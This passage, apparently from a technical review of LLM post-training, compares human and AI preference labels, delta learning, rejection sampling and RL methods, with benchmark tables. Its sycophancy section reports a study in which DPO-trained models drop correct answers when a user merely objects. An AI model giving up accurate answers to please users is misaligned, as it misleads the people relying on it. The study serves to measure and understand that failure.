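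Human labels can also reward behaviour that a developer doesn't want. Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers compare answers from anonymous models. Training on its 2023 data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and training on its 2024 data lowered it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. In the other five categories, however, the model trained on the 2023 data averaged 52.2, above the SFT model's 49.8 and close to the 52.5 of the model trained on the full Nectar dataset.

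Ivison and colleagues ranked the quality of preference data as the most important of the four factors they studied, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback raised the SFT model's average score by 4.2 points. Using PPO instead of DPO added 0.7 points on average across five datasets, and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters added another 0.6. More mathematical and programming prompts gave no overall gain, although training on GSM8K's own prompts with a large reward model raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The ranking treats each preference dataset as a whole, so it doesn't show that the labels are responsible for the effect of data quality.

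They also trained reward models on a mixture of human, synthetic and web data more than four times as large as UltraFeedback. At 13 billion parameters, the mixture raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But PPO with this reward model produced a slightly worse assistant, which averaged 61.6 instead of 62.2. With larger reward models, the mixture lowered the average by one point. Adding human labels didn't help here, though the web data may have cancelled out any benefit.

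### Changing only the AI judge

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues held the prompts and responses fixed and compared five AI judges. Each judge labelled responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and DPO trained a separate model on each set of labels:

| Judge | Average of 12 tests | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 |
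| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.9 | 21.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 | 58.2 |

The averages span only 0.7 points. If DPO runs vary about as much between random seeds as Tülu's 8B SFT runs did, the first three judges are too close to rank. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was easy to use, fast and cheaper per request. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show whether any of these judges labels as well as people do, and five models that share a bias would also produce similar results.

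Another experiment did include human-labelled data, but it changed the responses as well as the labels, so their effects can't be separated. Lambert and colleagues took prompts from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, both labelled by people, and from UltraFeedback, labelled by a GPT model. They generated new responses, had GPT-4o judge them, and got better results from DPO than with the original datasets. Newer responses could account for all three gains, since results improved even for UltraFeedback, which already had AI labels.

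### Length, style and similar judges

A common objection to AI labels is that judges reward features such as length or position instead of quality. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2's choice could depend on which response came first, especially with smaller judges, so they asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. Length is harder to deal with because people also favour longer responses. The policies trained on AI labels and on human labels both wrote longer responses than the SFT model. Both still beat it after a correction for length, so length didn't explain the whole gain.

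A judge may also favour text written in its own style. This matters for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated its own answers alongside those of other models. The main comparison by Lee and colleagues doesn't test for this bias, because OpenAI and Anthropic had collected the pairs before PaLM 2 existed. In their direct-rating experiment on helpful dialogue, however, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so at first the judge was rating its own writing. Human raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. The judge may still have favoured its own style, but its ratings clearly also reflected qualities that people valued.

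A related problem is that test scores may be inflated when similar models label the training data and score the tests. About four-fifths of UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF at equal size came from truthfulness and instruction-following, where language models did some or all of the scoring. Models also scored safety, where HH-RLHF was slightly ahead. But Llama 3.1 405B's labels led to a slightly higher AlpacaEval 2 score than any GPT model's, even though a GPT-4 model judges that test, so a preference peculiar to the GPT family can't have made much difference there. The human ratings collected by Lee and colleagues are still stronger evidence than these benchmark scores, because the test can't detect preferences that Llama and GPT models share but people don't.

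### When people disagree

All these comparisons treat human preferences as the standard, but people's preferences often differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels behind two human-labelled datasets. Four annotators compared each pair in MultiPref, and three to five rated each response in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting those with only ties or slight preferences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

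Most of this disagreement had causes other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response contributed in only 14% and 24%. Other causes included unclear requests, formatting and taste. For example, one parent might prefer an explanation of why the sky is blue that includes a long comparison to waves in a pond, while another might prefer the same explanation without it, and neither label would be wrong.

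Zhang and colleagues found that a standard reward model favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even if it was trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. They also found that LLM judges consistently picked a winner where people were split. A judge's labels can therefore look less noisy than human ones partly because they reflect a single set of preferences. Developers who want to know where users disagree need several people's labels for the same pair.

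Several AI judges wouldn't necessarily disagree on the same questions as human raters. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which compares 21 LLM judges on subjective questions, includes 23 cases for human raters, 21 of them chosen because the models disagreed. That selection could miss questions that divide people but not models.

AI labels still depend on people. Most judges are assistants trained partly on human preferences, so their labels reuse earlier human judgements at a lower price. Any blind spots in those judgements can carry over to the new model. PaLM 2 is a partial exception, since the versions that Lee and colleagues used had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. Even so, people wrote the labelling instructions, and the researchers chose the best prompt for each task by checking PaLM 2's answers against human labels.

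## Do prompts and responses matter more than the labels?

When Ai2 had five AI judges label the same preference pairs, the resulting models' average scores differed by only 0.7 points. Ai2 also varied the other parts of a preference pair, the prompt and the two responses, first for Tülu 3 and later for its Olmo models. Some changes to the responses moved the average score by several points.

### More prompts, or more pairs per prompt

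When Lambert and colleagues added pairs with new prompts to their preference data, scores rose noticeably on several tests. In another experiment, they kept UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts and formed more pairs from the four responses to each. Four responses allow six pairs, so the largest version, with 383,000 pairs, included nearly every possible pair. The model trained on it had about the same average score as the one trained on 64,000 pairs, and did slightly worse on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a test of reading comprehension.

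The extra pairs add little because they repeat one ranking. If GPT-4 has rated response A above B and B above C, pairing A with C adds no information. The extra pairs include responses that a single pair leaves out, but no new kinds of request. In the first experiment, new prompts made training both longer and more varied. The 383,000 pairs also lengthened training but brought no gain, so variety is the more likely cause of the first experiment's gain.

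It also mattered a little whether the model had already seen the prompts during SFT. Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts from the SFT mixture with prompts that they had left out of it, drawn from the same datasets. The unused prompts gave a slightly higher average. WildChat looks like an exception, but there the comparison was a different one. They added unused WildChat prompts to a mixture that already contained the reused ones, and didn't test one kind directly against the other. All the mixtures below also include pairs from SFT prompts and two sets of prompts with constraints:

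| Added to the mixture | Average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.59 |
| Unused WildChat prompts | 61.76 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 61.83 |
| UltraFeedback and reused WildChat prompts | 62.27 |
| UltraFeedback, reused and unused WildChat prompts | 61.55 |
| UltraFeedback and reused WildChat prompts, persona pairs with constraints | 61.99 |

Adding the unused prompts to the best mixture lowered the average by 0.7 points. Even that difference may not be real, because another entry in the published results appears to list the same sources as the best mixture, with an average of 61.25. If the sources are the same, two runs can differ by a full point, more than any gap in the table. The last row has the same sources as the final 8B mixture, for which Ai2 accepted a slightly lower average in return for a better IFEval score.

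The main question about responses was whether the policy should write some of them. Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and built three sets of response pairs. In the first set, other models wrote both responses. In the second, an early Tülu SFT model wrote one response in every pair. The third combined the first two, with each model contributing the same number of responses. Including Tülu's own responses raised the average score above the first set's.

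Pairs aimed at particular skills were less reliable. The persona pairs for mathematics and code, which Ai2 left out of its final mixtures, slightly lowered the average, perhaps because GPT-4o's ratings are a weak signal for such tasks.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can reverse a comparison between mixtures. At 70B, with a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, an earlier mixture averaged 72.7 and the final one 71.1. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the earlier mixture averaged 71.2 and the final one 74.4. Testing only the higher rate would therefore have led to choosing the weaker mixture. The final mixtures' lead over UltraFeedback is convincing only if both datasets were trained on at a suitable rate.

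### How two weak responses can teach a stronger model

Tülu 3's recipe uses strong models to write most of the responses and another strong model to judge them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether either task needs a strong model. They propose that training on a pair of responses can improve a model that already writes better than both, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

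Suppose a capable model trains on two clumsy answers to the sky prompt. The chosen one explains scattering, and the rejected one claims that the sky reflects the ocean. SFT on the chosen answer would teach the model the clumsy style along with the physics. In DPO, the clumsiness largely cancels because both answers share it, so the model mainly learns the physics.

To test this, Geng and colleagues removed every response in UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

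A second experiment counted the bold section headings in each response, which a program can do. The 3B Llama assistant wrote 5.9 headings on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4, as expected from imitation. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The pairs favoring three headings over two set no upper limit, so DPO can move a model well past the chosen responses.

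The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues used 50,000 prompts to train the 8B Llama assistant to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B version. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2.

They also proved a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a single vector. In their setting, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the perfect one. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Training pushes the student towards the labels of a better teacher and away from those of a worse one. At the start, this improves the student if

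$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ to the worse one. The last quantity, $s$, measures how closely the student's errors line up with the difference between the teachers' errors.

A student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ classifies about 80% of cases correctly, and teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 classify about 67% and 60% correctly. The first term is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, $s$ is close to zero and the student improves, although both teachers are less accurate. If $s$ is above 0.09, the student gets worse. Unrelated errors rarely point in similar directions when the vectors have many dimensions, so most pairs of teachers improve the student, as long as training stops before the student also learns their errors. The assumption that errors are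 unrelated is less safe for language models, because models trained on similar text may share many errors.

### Replacing GPT-4o with two small Qwen models

Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3 8B without using any model above 3 billion parameters. They kept the 271,000 prompts and the SFT model that Ai2 had started from. Qwen2.5 3B wrote all the chosen responses and Qwen2.5 1.5B all the rejected ones, and no judge compared them. They also tried two other pairs of writers:

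| Preference pairs | Chosen writer's own average | Student's average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3's pairs, judged by GPT-4o | various | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

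Across 11 tests, data from the best pair of small models matched Tülu 3's data on average, although GPT-4o gave its chosen responses a mean rating of only 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's. Its average was 0.4 points higher, but nearly all of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, so it would be wrong to call the data better. The recipe also worked on Ai2's OLMo 2 7B after SFT. Response pairs from the same two small models raised its 11-test average from 50.0 to 55.0, and Ai2's own judged pairs raised it to 54.8.

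However, Qwen2.5 3B averaged slightly higher than the student and scored 63.1 on MATH, compared with the student's 31.2, so it wasn't really a weaker teacher. The 1.5B model is a better test of a weaker teacher. It averaged 11 points less than the student and solved 66.2% of the GSM8K problems, yet DPO on its responses raised the student's average by 2.1 points and the student's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8.

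Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or four cents per pair, far below the $150,000 that 2023 prices would suggest. Dropping GPT-4o as the judge therefore saves little money compared with the other costs of building a model. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computing. The developer also no longer needs access to a stronger model.

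To separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses, they had GPT-4o rate the responses of the 3B and 1.5B models and trained on its choices instead. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, so the new labels reversed about one pair in five. The average score fell only from 63.4 to 62.9. Most tests gave similar results with either set of labels, but AlpacaEval 2 was the main exception.

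Changing which models wrote the responses had a much larger effect than correcting individual labels. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all possible pairs of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used the same prompts for every dataset and always marked the larger model's response as the preferred one. The resulting averages ranged from below the SFT model's 57.2 to at least 63.4. The labels still have to be right on the whole, as the reversed pairs showed.

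The average rose with the gap in quality between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The strength of the model that wrote the chosen responses mattered less. Once it was about as good as the student, using a stronger model added little, and DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model produced a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model. However, the student had already been through SFT on strong models' answers, which may have left less to gain from further SFT.

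Two datasets, in which the 72B model's responses were chosen over the 32B or 14B model's, made the student worse. Training on them lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, which DPO's loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both models that wrote the responses are much stronger than the student, because DPO then makes good responses less likely.

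### Olmo 3 combines both methods

Ai2 soon used the method in Olmo, a family of models for which it also releases the pre-training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used delta learning to build the preference data for two versions, Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. For Instruct, they added multi-turn conversations and controlled response length to encourage concise answers.

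Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, list the three parts of the Instruct data:

| Pairs | How Ai2 built them |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one |
| 125,000 | GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 open models |
| 10,000 | Conversations of several turns |

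The first part has no judge, while the second has a judge and many writers. The mixture avoids relying entirely on either method, and it gave researchers public data to compare the two.

### When one pair of writers isn't enough

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results when a single pair of models generated all the responses. They started from the preference data for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, in which many models generated the responses and an LLM judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model from the same family.

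The original data raised the 1B SFT model's average on four tests by 4.80 points. Data from five single model pairs, with one model supplying the preferred responses and the other the rejected ones, lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. The best pair, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3, raised the test average by 0.67 points. The two OLMo 2 pairs and the pair from Google's Gemma 2 lowered it by 0.44 to 0.88 points.

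They repeated the test on other models, and also tried using nine writers without a judge. For this version they sorted the writers into three tiers by benchmark scores and always chose the response from the higher tier:

| Change in the student's average | Many writers, judged | Five single pairs, mean | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, after SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
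| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The last four rows cover seven tests. More writers helped three of the four models even without a judge, but all four did better with the judged data.

Curci and colleagues explain the gap by features that identify the writer instead of the better answer. Suppose the chosen writer uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected writer in a share $p_r$. A rule that prefers the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, then predicts the label with accuracy

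$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time without considering what either response says. Collecting more pairs from the same writers doesn't change this. With a varied pool of writers, responses from the one who likes bullet points are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the rule becomes less useful, though it still helps if stronger models tend to use more bullet points.

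Length was one such feature. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% of the original data. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs also did poorly, and their chosen response was longer less than half the time. But a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and how each answer was marked, could usually tell chosen from rejected GSM8K solutions for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and it separated them perfectly for another pair of models.

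During training, the students distinguished chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately with single pairs than with the original data, but their benchmark scores improved less. One would expect this if they had learned to recognise the writer. The evidence is indirect, since Curci and colleagues didn't retrain the students with the formatting differences removed.

The training settings also differed between datasets. Higher learning rates often damaged the models trained on single pairs, so the researchers extended the search to lower rates for most of these runs. This should have made the comparison fairer to single pairs, but the need for it also shows how much the outcome depends on the learning rate.

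It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues had much more success with the same idea. Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen2.5 pair that had worked so well for Tülu 3, and all their students except the 1B model were finished assistants. For the 1B model, the models that wrote the rejected responses may have been too good. The student solved 51.9% of the GSM8K problems before DPO, while the model that wrote the rejected responses solved 67.5% in both OLMo 2 pairs and 79.5% in the Gemma pair. DPO was therefore lowering the probability of solutions that were often better than the student's own. This explanation fits the failures that Geng and colleagues saw with the largest Qwen models, but not their result for Qwen2 1.5B, which solved only 53.4% yet gained more from OLMo 2 32B over 1B than from any other single pair.

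### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

Blank and colleagues found a side effect that the usual benchmarks would miss. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study could answer correctly, then objected to the answer. They used eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?", that didn't suggest another answer. The share of correct answers that a model then changed to wrong ones is its rate of sycophantic agreement. Six further objections named a particular wrong answer, and the table shows these separately:

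| Training | No answer suggested | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| DPO on the full mixture | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs, reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| SFT on the chosen responses of the full mixture | 21.3% | 98.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
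| DPO on Tülu 3's own pairs | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| DPO on Tülu 3's prompts with Qwen3 pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

When the objection named no alternative, the rate more than doubled during Olmo 3's DPO stage and stayed at 33.0% after RLVR. The Qwen3 pairs raised it about three times as much as the GPT-judged pairs did. SFT on the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO on the full mixture did. Six other preference-training methods gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO.

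The pairs contain almost nothing that resembles the test. Only 4% of the data are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just eleven examples. As judged by an LLM, the chosen responses agreed with the user's views no more often than the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues also tried to find the responsible pairs by comparing their effect on the model's internal activity with the change DPO caused. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs had little effect.

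The cause seems to be a difference between the writers. Under the same objections, Qwen3-32B changed 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained students on responses from 15 pairs of writers and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates predicted the student's rate well, with an $R^2$ of 0.76. The student trained on the Qwen3 pairs was far more sycophantic than either writer, much as the Llama model had used far more headings than there were in the responses it learned from. The effect grew with the number of response pairs. Training on a random 10,000 of the Qwen3 pairs gave a rate of 14.3%, and training on 75,000 gave 31.1%, almost as much as the full mixture.

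Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated the answer changes, but accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model more often failed to reach an answer within the length limit.

The Tülu 3 test is the most direct comparison because it used the same prompts and the same SFT model with both kinds of pair. Tülu 3's own pairs lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while the Qwen3 pairs raised it to 27.0%. But when the objection named a wrong answer, both datasets made Tülu less sycophantic, by similar amounts. Olmo 3 had almost no room to get worse on those objections. The Qwen3 pairs therefore made the models more likely to abandon an answer when challenged, but not more likely to accept an answer the user proposed.

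Blank and colleagues recommend letting a judge choose among responses from a large pool of models, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. That changes both the source of the responses and their labels, so their experiments don't show which of the two protects the model. Having a judge relabel the Qwen3 pairs would separate the two effects. The earlier relabelling by GPT-4o suggests that new labels alone wouldn't be enough. GPT-4o still preferred the larger Qwen model's response four times out of five, so most of the difference between the two models' responses would have remained in the data.

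## When does rejection sampling pay?

Meta used rejection sampling to select training answers for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Ai2 tried it for Tülu 3 and left it out of the final recipe. Neither developer published scores with and without the method. Most controlled comparisons use problems with checkable answers.

### Why Ai2 dropped it

Lambert and colleagues describe a procedure in which a model trained on the first version of the data writes several new responses to each SFT prompt. A reward model or an LLM judge ranks these and the original response, and the best one goes into the next SFT set. The developer then runs the full pipeline on the new data and repeats the process until scores stop improving.

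Ai2 found that rejection sampling brought minimal gains for the computing it required. Publicly available models had trouble picking the best response, and results were much better when the original response stayed among the candidates. Ai2 gives no figures and doesn't discuss why Meta had more success, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

One likely reason is the quality of the original responses. Strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written many of the answers in Tülu's SFT set, and an 8B model will rarely write better ones. Meta's samples didn't have to improve on such strong answers. Llama 2's samples were often as good as the annotators' own answers, and Llama 3's were mostly responses to new prompts that had no GPT-4o answer.

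A weak judge makes this problem worse. Suppose the original response is one standard deviation better than the policy's average response, and the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.5. Under the normal model used earlier for best-of-$K$, the judge's top pick from ten samples is on average only 0.77 standard deviations better than the policy's average, so replacing the original with it makes the data worse. Breaking even would take about thirty samples, compared with four for a perfect judge.

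Meta's reward models were probably better suited to this purpose, because they were trained on annotators' comparisons of recent Llama responses. Training on such labels raised the accuracy of the first Qwen's reward model on Qwen responses from 62.7% to 74.8%. In the normal model, these accuracies correspond to correlations of about 0.39 and 0.70, and the highest-scoring of ten responses would be 0.60 and 1.08 standard deviations above average, respectively. In this example, only the more accurate reward model would improve on the original response.

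The number of rounds is a less convincing explanation. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3 and collected new comparisons for each, so its reward model improved along with the policy. Ai2 may have stopped too early to see a benefit, but more rounds with the same weak judge would also have compounded the judge's mistakes.

### Reward models and verifiers in Tülu 3

Ai2 had similar trouble with other methods that use a reward model to score the policy's latest responses, including online DPO, which Alibaba had used for Qwen2. Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model on about 80,000 public preference pairs, then trained it further on mathematical pairs that included Tülu's own responses. After 200,000 episodes of online DPO on mathematical problems, GSM8K scores had improved little or not at all, and MATH scores had fallen. Changing the temperature and the KL penalty didn't help, and the team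 didn't pursue the method much further.

This result suggests that training a reward model on the policy's own responses isn't enough if the labels are poor, as an LLM's ratings of mathematical solutions may be.

PPO with a reward model did no better than ordinary DPO, although it used 14 times the machine time. In an earlier test on UltraFeedback, PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 in two settings, both below the 55.7 of the SFT model it started from. More tuning might have closed the gap, but each attempt would have taken much more machine time than one with DPO.

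PPO worked better once a verifier supplied the reward. For RLVR, Ai2 used 7,473 problems from GSM8K's training set, 7,500 from MATH's, and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints. In separate runs on each kind of prompt, training raised the score on the matching test, although the average over all tests didn't always rise. The final RLVR run for the 8B model took 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for its DPO stage.

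Lambert and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward model by running RLVR on GSM8K with the verifier's reward alone and with the reward model's score added, trying six KL penalty weights for each. The verifier alone gave better GSM8K scores, and adding the reward model made the average over all tests more erratic. A likely cause is that the reward model scores some correct solutions higher than others for reasons such as style, so the policy learns those preferences too.

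Some combinations of the two may still work. Alibaba's formula for Qwen2.5-Math always gave a correct response a higher reward than a wrong one, and Alibaba trained the reward model on checked answers instead of general preferences. Ai2 got its best RLVR scores when it initialized PPO's value model from its general reward model.

RLVR also helped Ai2's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Its MATH score had fallen from 63.4 to 59.9 during DPO, and 75 steps of RLVR on MATH's training problems raised it to 67.3. Meta had found that training its own 405-billion-parameter model on the model's output didn't help. Ai2's model also learned from its own output, but a verifier checked whether its answers were correct.

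### Keeping the solutions with the right answer

A verifier can also select responses for SFT. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave this method the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first trained LLaMA models on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and their written solutions. Each model then wrote 100 new solutions to every problem. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they trained the base model again on the original and new solutions together:

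| Model | GSM8K after SFT | GSM8K after rejection sampling | Correct solutions per problem, out of 100 | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33B model wrote the most correct solutions and gained nothing from them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since the model had already trained on these problems and so mostly repeated the solutions it had seen. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which increased the model's distinct solutions to 4.77 per problem, but didn't search for the best temperature because sampling from a model this large took too long.

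For the smaller models too, the variety of solutions mattered more than their number. Keeping every correct solution gave about ten times as many as keeping only the distinct ones, but roughly the same accuracy. More sampling adds variety slowly. The 7B model found 1.17 distinct solutions per problem with one sample, 2.20 with twelve and 5.25 with a hundred. These counts overstate the variety, since they treat 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different.

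Combining solutions from several models worked better. The four smaller models together supplied 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, and training on this pool raised LLaMA 7B to 49.3. Training the 33B model on the same pool plus its own solutions raised it from 54.6 to 57.9. Only 6.5% of the solutions in this larger pool came from the 33B model alone, so it learned mainly from weaker models that had found different ways to reach the same answers. A 65B model gained nothing from the smaller models' pool.

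The method cost very little compared with pre-training. For LLaMA 7B, sampling took about 10 GPU-hours, while pre-training had taken 82,000.

### Compared with online reinforcement learning

Yuan and colleagues compared rejection sampling with SFT alone. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with online reinforcement learning. Their version, called RAFT, takes 1,024 problems at a time, samples four responses to each from the current policy, trains on the correct ones and repeats. RAFT++ adds two features of PPO, a correction for samples that are slightly out of date and a limit on the size of each update. They tuned every method separately and averaged accuracy over three mathematical tests:

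| Method | Trains on wrong responses? | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| DPO in repeated rounds | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO on both. A little mathematics explains why they are so close. Let $v_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be the policy's chance of solving the problem. If the developer samples $K$ responses from the current policy and trains on all the correct ones, the average push on the parameters is

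$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right] = K\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)$$

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 pushes in the same direction on average. GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward, which makes wrong responses less likely. For any one problem, this mainly reduces random error without changing the average direction. The match depends on samples coming from the current policy, so it no longer holds when training continues for long on old samples.

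Wrong responses did make a difference later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. As entropy fell, the responses became more alike and the model found fewer new solutions. When they let token probabilities rise further in each update, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training.

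Problems the model has already mastered may contribute to this. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, all four responses are correct in 66% of groups. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but RAFT++ trains on all four responses. These updates cancel out on average, but in any single run they raise the probability of whichever responses the model happened to sample.

Training on wrong responses can also do harm. REINFORCE, which here gave each wrong response a reward of −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. In tests on the Llama model, REINFORCE improved most when Xiong and colleagues dropped the problems with no correct response. On those problems, it makes every sampled response less likely without a correct one to favour. They conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores such problems. One of their results doesn't fit this well, because subtracting the group's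 mean reward also cancels out those problems but didn't improve REINFORCE.

SFT can also use wrong responses. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) join selected wrong attempts to a correct solution, with a prompt to reflect in between, so that the training data shows how to recover from a mistake. They report consistent gains over ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, particularly on hard problems.

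### Sampling only once

RAFT takes new samples at every iteration, which makes it almost a form of online reinforcement learning. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested the simpler version, which samples once from the starting model. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and report one number, such as how many remain. For rejection sampling, the Qwen3 4B base model wrote 192 responses to each prompt and then trained on the correct ones. GRPO used 19,200 responses in total, spread over 300 steps, with an update after each step. The base model solved 67.3% of the test problems before either kind of training:

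| Training prompts | After rejection sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 problems of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 of the mixed problems, solved one to seven times in eight attempts | 66.9% | 77.8% |

GRPO beat rejection sampling, which barely changed the base model's accuracy, by 8 to 11 points. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since Chaudhry tried nine settings for each rejection-sampling run and only one for GRPO. Chaudhry had originally planned only the comparison on 73 problems, in which GRPO had more samples. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results. In those, both methods had the same number of samples, and the gap was nearly as large.

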